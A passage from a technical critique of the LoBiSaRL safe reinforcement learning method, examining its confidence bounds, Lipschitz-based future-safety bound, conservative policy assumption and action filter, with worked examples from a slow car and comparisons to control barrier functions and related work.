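The independence condition fails too, because LoBiSaRL uses past labels to decide what to do next. For example, if an agent repeats an action until it receives an unsafe label and then switches to another, the sequence of actions alone shows that every label for the first action was safe except the last. Given the features, those labels are no longer random, so a theorem about independent labels does not apply.

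LoBiSaRL's lemma also states that the bound holds for all state-action pairs at once, whereas the proof by Li and colleagues covers only one fixed set of features at a time. This matters when an agent compares several actions, because it tends to choose those whose safety it has overestimated. The usual remedy is to divide Δ by the number of comparisons. For 200 pairs fixed in advance, the number of step-action combinations in one episode of LoBiSaRL's experiment, this raises the number of labels required from 13,000 to about 30,000.

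### A bound for every step

An agent recalculates its bound as labels arrive and acts on it each time. A 95% guarantee for each bound separately is therefore not enough, because all the bounds need to hold at once.

In *Efficient computation of mixture confidence sequences in generalized linear models*, Di Caterina, Pace and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups with success rates of 20% and 25% and recalculated a textbook 90% interval after every batch of data. Across 10,000 simulations, the share in which at least one interval had missed the true value rose rapidly towards 100% as data accumulated. That share stayed below 10% when they used confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to contain the true value at all sample sizes at once with the stated probability.

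The extra width is moderate. For the car's 200 labels, one of their formulas gives 1.39 ± 0.82 at 95% confidence, compared with ±0.49 for an interval that is checked only once. About 590 labels would reduce the half-width to 0.5. These figures rely on a normal approximation and on independent observations, so they show how much repeated checking widens the interval but give no guarantee for an agent that chooses its own data.

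Researchers have confused these two kinds of guarantee. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (Wu, 2026) examines a widely used error bound for a form of linear regression that gives old data less weight. Researchers had claimed that the bound holds at all times together, but it is valid only for a single time fixed in advance. In a simple counterexample, the error exceeds the bound at some point with probability one. The result does not concern logistic models, but LoBiSaRL's lemma is unclear on the same point. It gives a probability that the bound holds without specifying whether this covers one dataset or every dataset the agent will see.

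For adaptive data, Li and colleagues use a different result. It limits the error of all the weights together:

‖ŵ − w*‖_W ≤ (σ/ξ) √( (m/2) log(1 + 2n/m) + log(1/Δ) )

Multiplying the right-hand side by ‖φ‖_{W⁻¹} gives the half-width of the confidence interval for any state-action pair. The bound holds for all pairs at once and at every step after an initial phase, even if the agent uses past labels to choose its actions.

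However, the printed radius appears to be too small by a factor of two. The proof uses a lemma that bounds the square of the accumulated noise by 4σ² times the expression under the root, so the factor in front of the root should be 2σ/ξ, not σ/ξ. With the corrected radius, the car needs about 18,000 evenly spread labels for a half-width of 0.5, rather than the 4,000 implied by the printed radius. With two features, the corrected adaptive bound therefore needs about 40% more labels than LoBiSaRL's 13,000. With ten features, it needs 13.5 million labels compared with LoBiSaRL's 1.6 million, because the radius grows with the number of features.

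The initial phase may also need to be longer than Li and colleagues require. They ask only that the smallest eigenvalue of W be at least 1. But ξ covers only weights within a distance of 1 from the true ones, so the argument works only once the estimate is that close. In the car example, this takes a smallest eigenvalue of about 2,000, or 4,000 labels. An eigenvalue of 1 does not even guarantee that an estimate exists. Two labels, one at each end of the range, are enough to reach it, and if both are safe, the likelihood equation has no solution.

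### When every label is safe

If the agent has received only safe labels, the likelihood equation requires the sum of (1 − μ(φ_j·ŵ))φ_j to be zero. The first feature is always positive, and 1 − μ is positive for any finite score, so no finite ŵ satisfies the equation. Larger weights always fit the data better, and the fitted probability approaches 100% without reaching it.

Statisticians call this problem separation. It arises whenever some choice of weights gives a positive score to every pair labelled safe and a negative score to every pair labelled unsafe. Error-free labels with a sharp boundary also cause it. In the earlier example with a boundary between 0.4 and 0.9, the best logistic curve is an infinitely steep step anywhere in that range. The logistic model is wrong for error-free labels, because under any finite weights the labels it produces are random.

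Separation makes the agent overconfident. A numerical solver stops at some large ŵ, so the fitted scores are also large. The margin β‖φ‖_{W⁻¹} does not grow with them because it depends on the features, not the labels. The lower bound can therefore exceed any threshold after a few safe labels. This is the normal case for a careful agent. If each of 10 initial labels is safe with a probability of 99%, all of them are safe 90% of the time.

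The standard remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² from the logarithm of the likelihood. The best weights are then always finite, but they depend on the penalty. With ten safe labels at u = 1 and no others, the fitted probability is 84% for λ = 1 and 97% for λ = 0.1. A bound built around a regularised estimate must therefore allow for the penalty. Another option is to consider only weights up to a known maximum length. With a maximum of √2, the same ten labels give a fitted probability of 80%, the highest the model permits.

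For simple tables of counts, Di Caterina and colleagues add 0.5 to each count. If all 100 labels are safe, the fitted score is log(100.5/0.5) ≈ 5.3, which corresponds to a 99.5% probability of being safe.

Designers can also supply unsafe examples from the start, such as recorded accidents, but these help only if some of them lie among the safe ones. If all the safe labels lie at u = 1 and all the unsafe ones at u = −1, weights still exist that separate them perfectly. Safe and unsafe examples never overlap when the labels are error-free, so an agent with such labels needs one of the other remedies.

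### Newer confidence bounds

Most of these conditions were avoidable before LoBiSaRL appeared. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) restates a bound that Faury and colleagues published in 2020 for logistic models. The bound holds at every step around a regularised estimate and needs no minimum-eigenvalue condition. It also measures the error using the slope of the link function at each observation, whereas Li and colleagues use the worst slope throughout. It does require a known limit S on the length of w*, but LoBiSaRL already assumes a limit of √m.

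Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, go further. They keep every weight vector whose fit is close enough to the best one. If L(w) is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and ŵ is the best estimate of length at most S, then for binary labels and all but very small n, the set contains the weights with

L(w) − L(ŵ) ≤ log(1/Δ) + m log( e(2S + S²)n/m )

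The proof holds even when the agent chooses its data adaptively. For any alternative weights w fixed in advance, the proof uses a running product that starts at 1. After each label, the product is multiplied by the probability of that label under w divided by its probability under the true weights w*. This factor averages 1 whatever features the agent chose, because the agent chose them before seeing the label. The product is therefore never negative and stays at 1 on average, so by Ville's inequality it has a probability of at most Δ of ever reaching 1/Δ. The same holds for an average of such products over many alternative weights. The true weights are therefore unlikely ever to fit much worse than the alternatives, and the set contains them at every step with a probability of at least 1 − Δ. The argument also holds when the agent does not fully control which states it visits, as long as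 the probability of a safe label depends only on the current state and action.

Lee and colleagues also give a simpler version in which the set is an ellipsoid around ŵ, with slopes taken at the estimate, so the half-width for any action is easy to calculate. The following figures are the number of labels each bound needs for a half-width of 0.5 at 95% confidence, assuming evenly spread features of length 1 and weights of length up to √m.

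| Bound | Two features | Ten features | Covers adaptive data at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoBiSaRL's formula, without the eigenvalue condition | 13,000 | 1.6 million | No |
| The same formula, with the condition | 4 million | 160 billion | No |
| Li and colleagues' adaptive radius, corrected | 18,000 | 13.5 million | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues' ellipsoid | 5,900 | 1.4 million | Yes |

The ellipsoid needs fewer labels than LoBiSaRL's formula, and its guarantee fits the way the agent collects data. Using the original set directly is better still, and about 2,000 labels are enough if the observed shares of safe labels are 80% and 50%, as in the car example. Replacing LoBiSaRL's bound with this one would fix its lemma and make the agent less cautious, but the agent would have to solve a small optimisation problem for each action.

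Work since then has mostly extended these methods. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) derives confidence sets from a game in which a forecaster assigns a probability to each label before seeing it. The forecaster rarely does much better than the true model. So if some forecaster is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best weights in hindsight, the true weights almost always fit nearly as well as the best ones too. A weight vector w is in the set if its likelihood is close enough to the supremum over all weights, so the set remains well defined under separation, when no weights attain that supremum.

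*Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) gives bounds around a regularised estimate that do not depend on the number of features, which may be infinite. The bounds use sets with a simple shape, so they are looser than those that more complicated sets would give. *Logistic Bandits with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{dT})$ Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) addresses the reward an agent loses while learning, without assuming that the available actions have varied features.

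*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) applies the approach of Faury and colleagues to the safety problem of classifying cases as they arrive. It adds a regularising term to the design matrix and, if the estimated weights fall outside the permitted range, moves them back into it. The paper uses the resulting bound because it simplifies the analysis, and notes that tighter ones exist.

### When the features are wrong

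All of these bounds assume that the true score is exactly a weighted sum of the chosen features. If it is not, more labels shrink the interval around the wrong value.

Suppose the car's features leave out whether the road is wet. At u = 1, a label is safe 95% of the time on a dry road and 35% of the time on a wet one, and the road is wet a quarter of the time, so 80% of labels are safe overall. After 13,000 evenly spread labels, LoBiSaRL's formula gives a lower bound of 71% on the probability of a safe label. The bound is correct for the average over wet and dry roads, and the agent has made no statistical error, but on a wet road the bound is about twice the true probability.

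The form of the sum can also be wrong. For the car with labels at u = 1 and u = −1, the model predicted 67% at u = 0 only because it assumes that the score changes linearly with u. If the true probability at u = 0 were 30%, the existing labels would not reveal the error, but a few hundred labels at u = 0 would.

A small error in the linear model can cause a much larger error in the estimated score. Suppose the true score is always within 0.1 of some weighted sum of the features. This gap can shift the probability of each label by up to 0.025, and converting probabilities back to scores magnifies the shift when the slope is as small as 0.075. In the car example with evenly spread labels, the worst-case error in the score is about 0.57, which exceeds the agent's target half-width of 0.5, and more labels do not reduce it. An agent with imperfect features therefore has to subtract a fixed allowance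 from ℓ in addition to the statistical margin. The labels alone cannot determine how large the allowance should be for actions the agent has never tried.

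## Bounding future safety with a conservative policy

The lower confidence bound ℓ concerns one action in the agent's current state, but the long-term constraint also covers later actions, in states the agent has not reached and cannot predict. LoBiSaRL bounds how far the state can move in the remaining steps, and how much the safety score can fall over that distance, without learning the transitions. If the score stays at or above the threshold z even after the largest possible fall, every later action is acceptable wherever the agent ends up.

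### Smooth features and small steps

LoBiSaRL assumes that similar state-action pairs have similar features. Let d_S be a distance between states and d_A a distance between actions. For any two pairs (s,a) and (s̄,ā),

‖φ(s,a) − φ(s̄,ā)‖ ≤ L_φ (d_S(s,s̄) + d_A(a,ā))

A function with such a limit is Lipschitz continuous, and the constant L_φ is the most that the features can change per unit of distance. Since the score is a weighted sum of the features and the weight vector has length at most √m, the score changes by at most √m·L_φ per unit. The limit rules out features that jump, so a cleaning robot could use its distance from the staircase as a feature, but not an indicator that switches from 0 to 1 at the top step.

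The other assumption concerns movement. The agent knows a conservative policy π♯, and from any state s, an action a can lead only to next states s′ with

d_S(s,s′) ≤ d̄ + η·d_A(a, π♯(s))

Under the conservative policy π♯, the state changes by at most d̄ per step. Each unit of difference between the agent's action and the conservative one adds at most η to that change. The actions π♯ takes in two states must also differ by at most L_♯ times the distance between those states. For a self-driving car, Wachi and colleagues suggest a policy that drives at a low constant speed.

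For example, suppose that a simplified car's state is its position in metres and its action is its speed for the next 0.1 s, in units of 5 m/s. Under the conservative policy, the car always drives at 0.2 m/s. It moves 2 cm per step, so d̄ = 0.02, and its speed doesn't depend on its position, so L_♯ = 0. Raising the speed by one unit moves the car another 0.5 m per step, so η = 0.5.

### From one step to the whole episode

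Let x_t be the deviation at step t, an upper limit on the distance between the agent's action and the conservative one. In one step, the state changes by at most d̄ + ηx_t. The action can change for three reasons: the agent was deviating from π♯ before the step, π♯ chooses a different action in the new state, and the agent deviates again after the step. Adding these gives

d_A(a_t, a_{t+1}) ≤ x_t + L_♯·d_S(s_t, s_{t+1}) + x_{t+1}

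The change in the score is at most √m·L_φ times the sum of the two distances:

|f*(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − f*(s_t, a_t)| ≤ L₁{L₂ + (L₃ − 1)x_t + x_{t+1}}

The three constants are

L₁ = √m·L_φ, L₂ = (1 + L_♯)d̄, L₃ = 2 + η(1 + L_♯)

L₁ converts distance into score. L₂ is the most that the state and the conservative action together can change in one step under π♯. L₃ is the penalty for one unit of deviation in the middle of an episode. It includes 1 for the change of action when the deviation begins, 1 for the change when it ends, and η(1 + L_♯) for the extra movement in between.

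Adding up the steps from t to the end of the episode gives the largest possible fall in the score, which is Lemma 2 of Wachi and colleagues:

F(t, x) = L₁{ L₂(T − t) + (L₃ − 1)x_t + L₃(x_{t+1} + … + x_{T−1}) + x_T }

The term L₂(T − t) is drift, which the agent cannot avoid even if it copies π♯ at every step. The other terms are zero if it does. The current deviation x_t costs only L₃ − 1 because the sum starts after the agent has chosen a_t, and the last deviation x_T costs only 1 because no step follows it. (In their conference slides, Wachi and colleagues print a minus sign before (L₃ − 1)x_t. With that sign, deviating now would appear to make the future safer. The derivation gives a plus.)

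The agent may therefore act if

ℓ(s_t, a_t) − F(t, x) ≥ z

This condition also covers the steps between t and T, because the possible fall up to an earlier step is never larger than F.

### Starting from the first state

F limits how much the score can fall from its present value, so the agent also needs a lower bound on that value. The bound from the generalised linear model is very weak when the agent has few labels. LoBiSaRL adds a bound that requires no labels beyond whatever established the score at the start. Let f♯(s₁) be the safety score of the conservative action in the initial state. Applying the same one-step limit from the beginning of the episode gives

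ℓ_Lipschitz(s_t, a_t) = f♯(s₁) − L₁{ L₂t + L₃(x₁ + … + x_{t−1}) + x_t }

Wachi and colleagues base this on their Lemma 3, which assumes that the first action is exactly the conservative one. The formula also holds without this assumption, because it includes the full L₃ for x₁, which is enough to cover a first action that differs from π♯. It is slightly more cautious than necessary because it counts t steps of drift when only t − 1 have taken place. LoBiSaRL uses the higher of its two lower bounds.

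If the agent relies on ℓ_Lipschitz, the condition for acting at any step before the last becomes

f♯(s₁) − L₁{ L₂T + L₃(x₁ + … + x_{T−1}) + x_T } ≥ z

This bound no longer depends on the current step t. The agent has a single deviation budget for the whole episode, and returning to where it started restores none of it. The model-based bound can restore some of the budget because it depends on the agent's current state.

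The agent could also recover some of it without any labels. It observes its state and can calculate the features of any pair, so it can measure how far they have moved:

f*(s_t, a_t) ≥ f♯(s₁) − √m·‖φ(s_t, a_t) − φ(s₁, π♯(s₁))‖

The proof of Lemma 3 uses this feature distance, then replaces it with the largest value the assumptions allow. Using the measured distance therefore never gives a weaker bound, and that bound holds even if the assumption about movement is false. An agent that returns to its initial state and takes the conservative action regains the full starting score. Only F, which concerns states the agent has not yet seen, needs a limit on movement.

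### How much deviation the margin allows

Suppose L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.02 and L₃ = 2.5. These values fit the simplified car if the features have L₁ = 1. An episode has T = 50 steps, the starting score is 5 and the threshold is 3. The logistic link function converts these two scores to probabilities of 99.3% and 95.3% that a single action is labeled safe.

The starting margin is 5 − 3 = 2. Drift uses 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 of it. The remaining 1.0, divided by a charge of 2.5 per unit, allows a total deviation of 0.4, or eight steps with a deviation of 0.05. (A deviation at the very last step is cheaper.) Longer episodes leave less:

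| Steps in the episode | Drift | Margin left | Total deviation allowed | Steps with a deviation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A deviation of 0.05 corresponds to 0.25 m/s. In a five-second episode, the car may therefore drive at 0.45 m/s for eight steps and must creep at 0.2 m/s for the rest, which takes it 1.2 m. In a ten-second episode, it must creep at 0.2 m/s throughout.

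Much of this caution comes from the way the proof adds up the steps. Each deviation costs one unit when it begins and another when it ends, although a car that speeds up and slows down again is back at its old speed. Comparing the actions at steps t and T directly removes most of these charges. The state moves by at most the sum of the individual steps, and the two actions differ by at most x_t + x_T plus L_♯ times that movement. The same assumptions then give

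|f*(s_T, a_T) − f*(s_t, a_t)| ≤ L₁{ L₂(T − t) + (L₃ − 2)(x_t + … + x_{T−1}) + x_t + x_T }

A deviation in the middle of the episode now uses up 0.5 of the safety margin per unit, down from 2.5. If the agent also tightens ℓ_Lipschitz in this way, the car can deviate by 0.05 in 39 of the 50 steps. The agent has to check the bound for every later step separately, because a deviation uses up the most margin while it lasts. The improvement does not reduce drift, so an episode of 100 steps still leaves no room for deviations.

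Adding features doesn't solve the problem of long episodes either. The limits on feature and weight vectors cap every score at √m, so a starting score of 5 needs at least 25 features. But L₁ contains the same factor √m. Dividing the condition for π♯ by √m shows that the starting margin can cover the drift only if

L_φ(1 + L_♯)d̄T ≤ 1 − z/√m

The left side is the most the features can change over an episode under π♯. For any positive threshold, it must be below 1, regardless of the number of features. In the example with 25 features, the limit is 0.4.

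### The limit covers every possible next state

The limit on movement has to hold for every possible next state. Gaussian noise, the usual model of random disturbances, has no largest value, so no finite d̄ satisfies the assumption. LoBiSaRL shares this problem with other methods. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) point out that unbounded disturbances eventually push a system out of any bounded set, so they limit the chance of leaving the set within a fixed number of steps.

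Designers could similarly ignore very rare disturbances and add their probability to the accepted chance of failure. Suppose wind shifts the simplified car by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ at each step. The chance that any of 50 shifts exceeds 3.7σ is about 1%. If the designers accept that risk, they can add 3.7σ to d̄. The drift then allows for 50 shifts of 3.7σ, all in the same direction, or about 186σ in total. However, independent shifts mostly cancel, and their sum stays within 20σ throughout the episode with at least 99% probability. At σ = 1 cm, the drift in the example rises from 1.0 to about 2.9, more than the entire margin. An agent with a model of the noise would need to allow for a drift of only about 1.2.

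The limit must also hold in every state, which is a problem for systems with momentum. Wachi and colleagues think the assumption holds for many physical systems, including control-affine ones, where the rate of change is f(s) + g(s)u for a control input u. If g is bounded, the effect of a deviation is bounded too, which gives η. But f(s) changes the state regardless of the input, and it is large for a fast vehicle.

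The car in the earlier example travels at 100 km/h and can brake at 5 m/s². Even with full braking, it moves about 2.75 m in the next tenth of a second. If its state space includes that speed, d̄ is at least 2.75 m, and the drift over 50 steps allows for 138 m of movement. The car would actually travel 76 m in that time and stop at about 77 m, yet the allowance grows to 275 m over 100 steps. A constant d̄ cannot account for braking making each later step shorter. LoBiSaRL's assumptions therefore suit a slow vehicle much better than the Formula 1 car that Wachi and colleagues use to motivate the method.

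The grid world where they test LoBiSaRL has the same problem in a simpler form. The agent can move up, right, down or left on a 20-by-20 grid, and episodes last 50 steps. Away from the walls, every action can move it by one square, so d̄ is at least 1 for any policy. Drift then allows for 50 squares of movement, though opposite corners are only 38 moves apart. For a positive threshold, ℓ_Lipschitz can permit an action only if the features of neighbouring squares differ by less than 0.02.

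Finally, LoBiSaRL takes L₁, L₂, L₃ and π♯ as inputs, so whoever supplies them must know how far any action can move the state, even without knowing the transition probabilities. The algorithm does not use new data to refine these limits, so if the true d̄ is twice the assumed value, the error remains and the real drift in the example uses up the whole margin.

Other methods use similarity to learn about the dynamics. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, the agent has a bound on how much the transition probabilities of two state-action pairs can differ. It can, for example, practise on a tightrope close to the ground and apply what it learns to one strung between two buildings. Its predictions about actions it has never taken therefore improve with experience, whereas LoBiSaRL's limit on movement does not change.

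### Where the starting score comes from

The bound from the first state starts from f♯(s₁), the score of the conservative action in the initial state. The agent receives only binary labels, which do not give the score, but Wachi and colleagues treat it as known and count ℓ_Lipschitz as correct with probability one in their proof.

The agent could estimate the score by repeating the conservative action, since every episode starts in s₁. A score of 5 means that 0.67% of labels are unsafe. Showing with 95% confidence that the score is at least 5 takes about 450 labels for the conservative action, all of them safe, and each episode gives one. Showing that the score is at least 4 takes about 165, but a score of 4 would just cover the drift in the example and leave no room for deviation. The agent has to act in all these episodes without a guarantee. The chance that the estimate is wrong must also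 be added to Δ, the accepted chance that the confidence bound fails.

More plausibly, the designers supply a lower limit on f♯(s₁) from engineering tests or long experience. For example, they may have good evidence that a vehicle driving slowly across an empty test area is very unlikely to cause harm. The bound is still valid with a lower limit instead of the exact score, but small errors in that limit matter. If the designers claim 5 and the true score is 4.5, the agent in the example calculates a safe total deviation of 0.4 when the correct value is 0.2.

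### Is the conservative policy a safe policy?

Wachi and colleagues present LoBiSaRL as a way to do without a policy known to be safe from any state. The difference is smaller than it looks, as becomes clear when the agent never deviates. With every x_t equal to zero, the condition based on ℓ_Lipschitz is

f♯(s₁) − L₁L₂T ≥ z

If this holds, π♯ keeps the safety score at or above z throughout the episode, so by the agent's own standard it is a known safe policy for the initial state. If the condition fails, deviating from π♯ only makes the left side smaller, so the bound permits no action. A new agent that relies on this bound can therefore start only if its conservative policy is already provably safe for the episode.

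Labels relax this requirement but do not remove it. Suppose the agent later uses the bound from the generalised linear model, and the condition for acting holds at some step t. The deviations in F are never negative, so the condition would also hold if the agent took its chosen action and then followed π♯ until the end. Whenever LoBiSaRL can certify an action, it has therefore also certified π♯ as a safe way to finish the episode. Labels let it do so from states where the bound from the first state is too weak, but the agent cannot safely collect those labels by acting if ℓ_Lipschitz permits no action.

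Unlike SABRE, LoBiSaRL does not need a policy that is safe everywhere, because states that the agent never reaches do not matter. It also does not have to assume that the policy is safe over a whole episode, since this follows from one starting score and a few constants. But "no known safe policy" is accurate only if it means no policy known to be safe from every state.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) state a similar requirement explicitly in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that satisfies the safety limit from the initial states under every model of the dynamics that fits the agent's prior knowledge. They also assume that, from any state, this policy's cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy. The agent follows a more ambitious policy until the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of the cautious policy's future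 cost would reach the limit, then switches to the cautious policy. The forecast comes from a learned model of the dynamics, so it becomes less pessimistic with experience. The proof allows Gaussian noise. However, SOOPER needs numerical costs, and it limits their expected discounted total, which is weaker than requiring safety at every step.

Smoothness alone cannot replace this kind of starting knowledge. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) assumes both smooth dynamics and an initial set of controls known to be safe.

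An agent can do without such knowledge if its designers accept violations. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, assume that every state has a safe action but do not tell the agent which one it is. Their agent tries risky actions early so that it can avoid them later. They measure violation by how far costs exceed the limit, and prove that the total over K episodes of H steps must grow at least in proportion to √(HK) in the worst case. Quadrupling the number of episodes doubles this minimum. The average violation per episode can still fall, which may be tolerable for an advertising system but not for a car.

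### Control barrier functions

Control engineers have a different way to ensure that a safe action does not lead to a state where no safe action is available. A control barrier function h is positive inside a chosen set of states, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) require that in every state some control input keeps h from falling faster than a rate that shrinks to zero at the boundary. If the controller always picks such an input, the system never leaves the set.

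For systems that move in discrete steps without noise, Cosner and colleagues give the condition as

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ α·h(s_t), with α between 0 and 1

The value of h can shrink by at most a fixed proportion at each step and cannot fall below zero, whereas LoBiSaRL's guaranteed score falls by a fixed amount. If both start with a margin of 2 and allow a fall of 0.02 in the first step (α = 0.99 for the barrier function), then after 100 steps LoBiSaRL's margin is gone even if the agent never deviates, while h is still at least 0.73. The barrier function protects the agent indefinitely because the controller steers away from the boundary as the agent approaches it. LoBiSaRL's guarantee subtracts the worst-case fall at every step, including those in which the agent moves towards safety.

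The controller can steer this way only if it knows where each input will take the system. It also needs a suitable function h, and Wachi and colleagues object that people must define h by hand and often struggle to find one. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) weakens that objection by constructing barrier functions with neural networks from samples of single transitions. It assumes Lipschitz continuous dynamics but does not need a model of them.

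Noise weakens a barrier function's guarantee but does not destroy it. According to *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025), keeping a random system inside a set with probability one is difficult, and bounding the chance of leaving it within a finite time is a promising alternative. Cosner and colleagues prove such a bound when the barrier condition holds on average. If h starts at its maximum and its expected value falls by at most 0.1% per step, the chance of leaving the set within 50 steps is at most 4.9%. The bound holds even for Gaussian noise, but the controller has to know the expected value of h after each action, which LoBiSaRL's agent cannot calculate.

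## Choosing each action

The bounds on present and future safety limit which actions the agent may take, but it still has to pick one at every step. In LoBiSaRL's Algorithm 1, a planner proposes an action with high expected reward, and a filter replaces the proposal if the agent cannot show that the action is safe.

### Algorithm 1 in order

Besides π♯ and the constants L₁, L₂ and L₃, the designers supply a starting value for a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier. At each step t of episode i, the agent then does the following:

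1. For each action, it calculates ℓ(s_t, a), the larger of the bound from the generalised linear model, ℓ_GLM, and the bound from the first state, ℓ_Lipschitz.
2. It looks for the policy π_t that maximises V_t^π(s_t) − λ_i{ (L₃ − 1)x_t + L₃(x_{t+1} + … + x_{T−1}) + x_T }. Here V_t^π(s_t) is the expected reward from step t to the end of the episode. The terms in braces are the part of the largest possible fall F that comes from deviations, without the factor L₁.
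3. It builds the set of permitted actions, A_t = { a : ℓ(s_t, a) − L₁[L₂(T − t) + (L₃ − 1)x_t] ≥ z }.
4. It takes the preferred action π_t(s_t) if that action is in A_t. Otherwise it takes the action in A_t that is nearest to the preferred one.
5. It observes the next state, the reward and the safety label, and updates its estimate of future reward.

After the episode, the agent adjusts λ. Wachi and colleagues do not specify when it refits the generalised linear model to the new labels.

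An action passes the test in step 3 if the agent could take it at step t, follow π♯ for the rest of the episode and keep the score at or above z throughout. The agent may still deviate from π♯ after step t, because each later deviation has to pass its own test.

In the printed definition of A_t, the deviation x_t does not depend on the candidate action, but it has to be the distance between that action and π♯(s_t). If the agent used the preferred action's deviation for every candidate, it would assign the conservative action a deviation it does not make, and might reject it.

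### One decision with three candidates

The following numbers are invented and continue the slow-car example, with L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.02, L₃ = 2.5, T = 50, a starting score of 5 and a threshold of 3. The car is at step 20, and its deviations so far add up to 0.38. It can drive at three speeds, and π♯ always chooses the lowest.

| Speed | Deviation | ℓ_Lipschitz | ℓ_GLM | Larger bound | Charge for later steps | Remainder | Permitted? |
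|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0 | 3.65 | 3.50 | 3.65 | 0.60 | 3.05 | Yes |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.08 | 3.57 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 0.72 | 3.23 | Yes |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.20 | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0.90 | 2.90 | No |

All three speeds are acceptable for the current step because their lower bounds exceed 3. The highest speed fails only because of what might happen in later steps. The middle speed passes because of the labels; with ℓ_Lipschitz alone, its remainder would be 2.85.

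The speed the planner proposes depends on λ. Suppose the expected rewards for the rest of the episode are 6.0, 6.2 and 6.5 if the car follows π♯ after this step. The penalty is 1.5λ times the deviation. At λ = 1, the totals after subtracting the penalty are 6.00, 6.08 and 6.20, so the planner proposes 1.2 m/s and the filter replaces it with 0.6 m/s, the nearest permitted speed. At λ = 2, the totals are 6.00, 5.96 and 5.90, so the planner proposes 0.2 m/s, although the filter would have allowed a higher speed.

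The nearest permitted action is not always the best one. If a car has to steer round an obstacle, the nearest permitted steering angle may lead into a dead end while one further away leads past the obstacle. The planner would have to search within A_t to find the better angle, but in Algorithm 1 it optimises first and the filter then corrects the result.

### The multiplier λ

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Lagrange multiplier as a learned penalty for violating a constraint. The penalty increases when the policy exceeds the constraint's limit and can decrease when the policy is safely within it. LoBiSaRL applies this penalty to deviations from π♯.

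Wachi and colleagues write the planner's problem as a max-min problem, in which λ takes whatever non-negative value makes the objective smallest. Read literally, this forces the agent to copy π♯. The deviation terms are never negative, so after any deviation, increasing λ lowers the objective without limit. A standard Lagrangian would subtract the available safety margin from the deviation terms, so λ would grow only if they exceeded that margin.

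Algorithm 1 brings the margin in through the update of λ. After episode i, the agent calculates its smallest margin,

H_i = min over t of { ℓ(s_t, π(s_t)) − z }

A large H means that the agent can afford to deviate more, so λ should fall. A small H calls for a higher λ. Wachi and colleagues give no formula for the update, only that it is "based on H_i". The obvious candidate, with a learning rate α, is

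λ_{i+1} = max{ 0, λ_i − αH_i }

This rule can move λ the wrong way because H leaves out the charge for later steps. Suppose that with 40 steps left, the preferred action in the slow-car example has a lower bound of 3.5. Its margin over the threshold is 0.5, but the charge for drift alone is 0.8, so the filter blocks it. If no other step has a smaller margin, H is 0.5 and λ falls, even though the planner's preferred action already leaves too little margin. Subtracting the charge for later steps from each margin would correct this.

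The learning rate α and the initial multiplier λ₁ also matter. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which describes a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, advises that a high λ₁ makes exploration safer but can interfere with the task. A high α makes the multiplier oscillate, and a low one slows learning. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute such oscillation to the usual update, which accumulates past errors and so tends to overshoot. They add terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem, even for methods with a single multiplier.

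### Why safety depends on the filter

In methods that rely on a multiplier alone, the agent violates the constraint during training whenever the multiplier is too small. In LoBiSaRL, a badly tuned λ lowers reward but does not make an unsafe action pass the filter. Even at λ = 0, when the planner ignores deviation, the agent can take only actions in A_t.

The penalty could not do this, however large λ is. It discourages deviation from π♯, but a large enough reward can outweigh any finite λ. A very high λ makes the planner copy π♯ whether or not π♯ is safe from the current state. The penalty also stays the same throughout an episode, so a deviation is penalized equally on an open road and next to a wall. Nor does it depend on ℓ, so a deviation that thousands of labels support gets the same penalty as one with no relevant labels.

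Oh et al. (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this division of labour works in general. If a filter replaces every action that could take the agent out of a set of states in which it can stay safe, the agent stays safe with any learning algorithm.

One of the filters in their experiments resembles LoBiSaRL's. It simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and accepts the action if the simulated car reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A second filter, which used a neural network to estimate safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than the two methods without a filter. LoBiSaRL has no model for running such simulations, so it uses the worst-case fall in the score instead.

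### Does a permitted action always remain?

Algorithm 1 chooses each action from A_t, the set of actions whose safety it can confirm at that moment. A_t can be empty, as shown by the following analysis of the published algorithm, which is not in the paper. Wachi and colleagues conclude that LoBiSaRL ensures at least one viable action until the end of the episode. If the bounds are correct, such an action does exist, because π♯ is safe after any action that passes the test, but Algorithm 1 may be unable to confirm that the action is safe.

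Suppose first that ℓ_Lipschitz is the larger bound at step t. The left side of the test for the chosen action is

f♯(s₁) − L₁{ L₂t + L₃(x₁ + … + x_{t−1}) + x_t } − L₁{ L₂(T − t) + (L₃ − 1)x_t }

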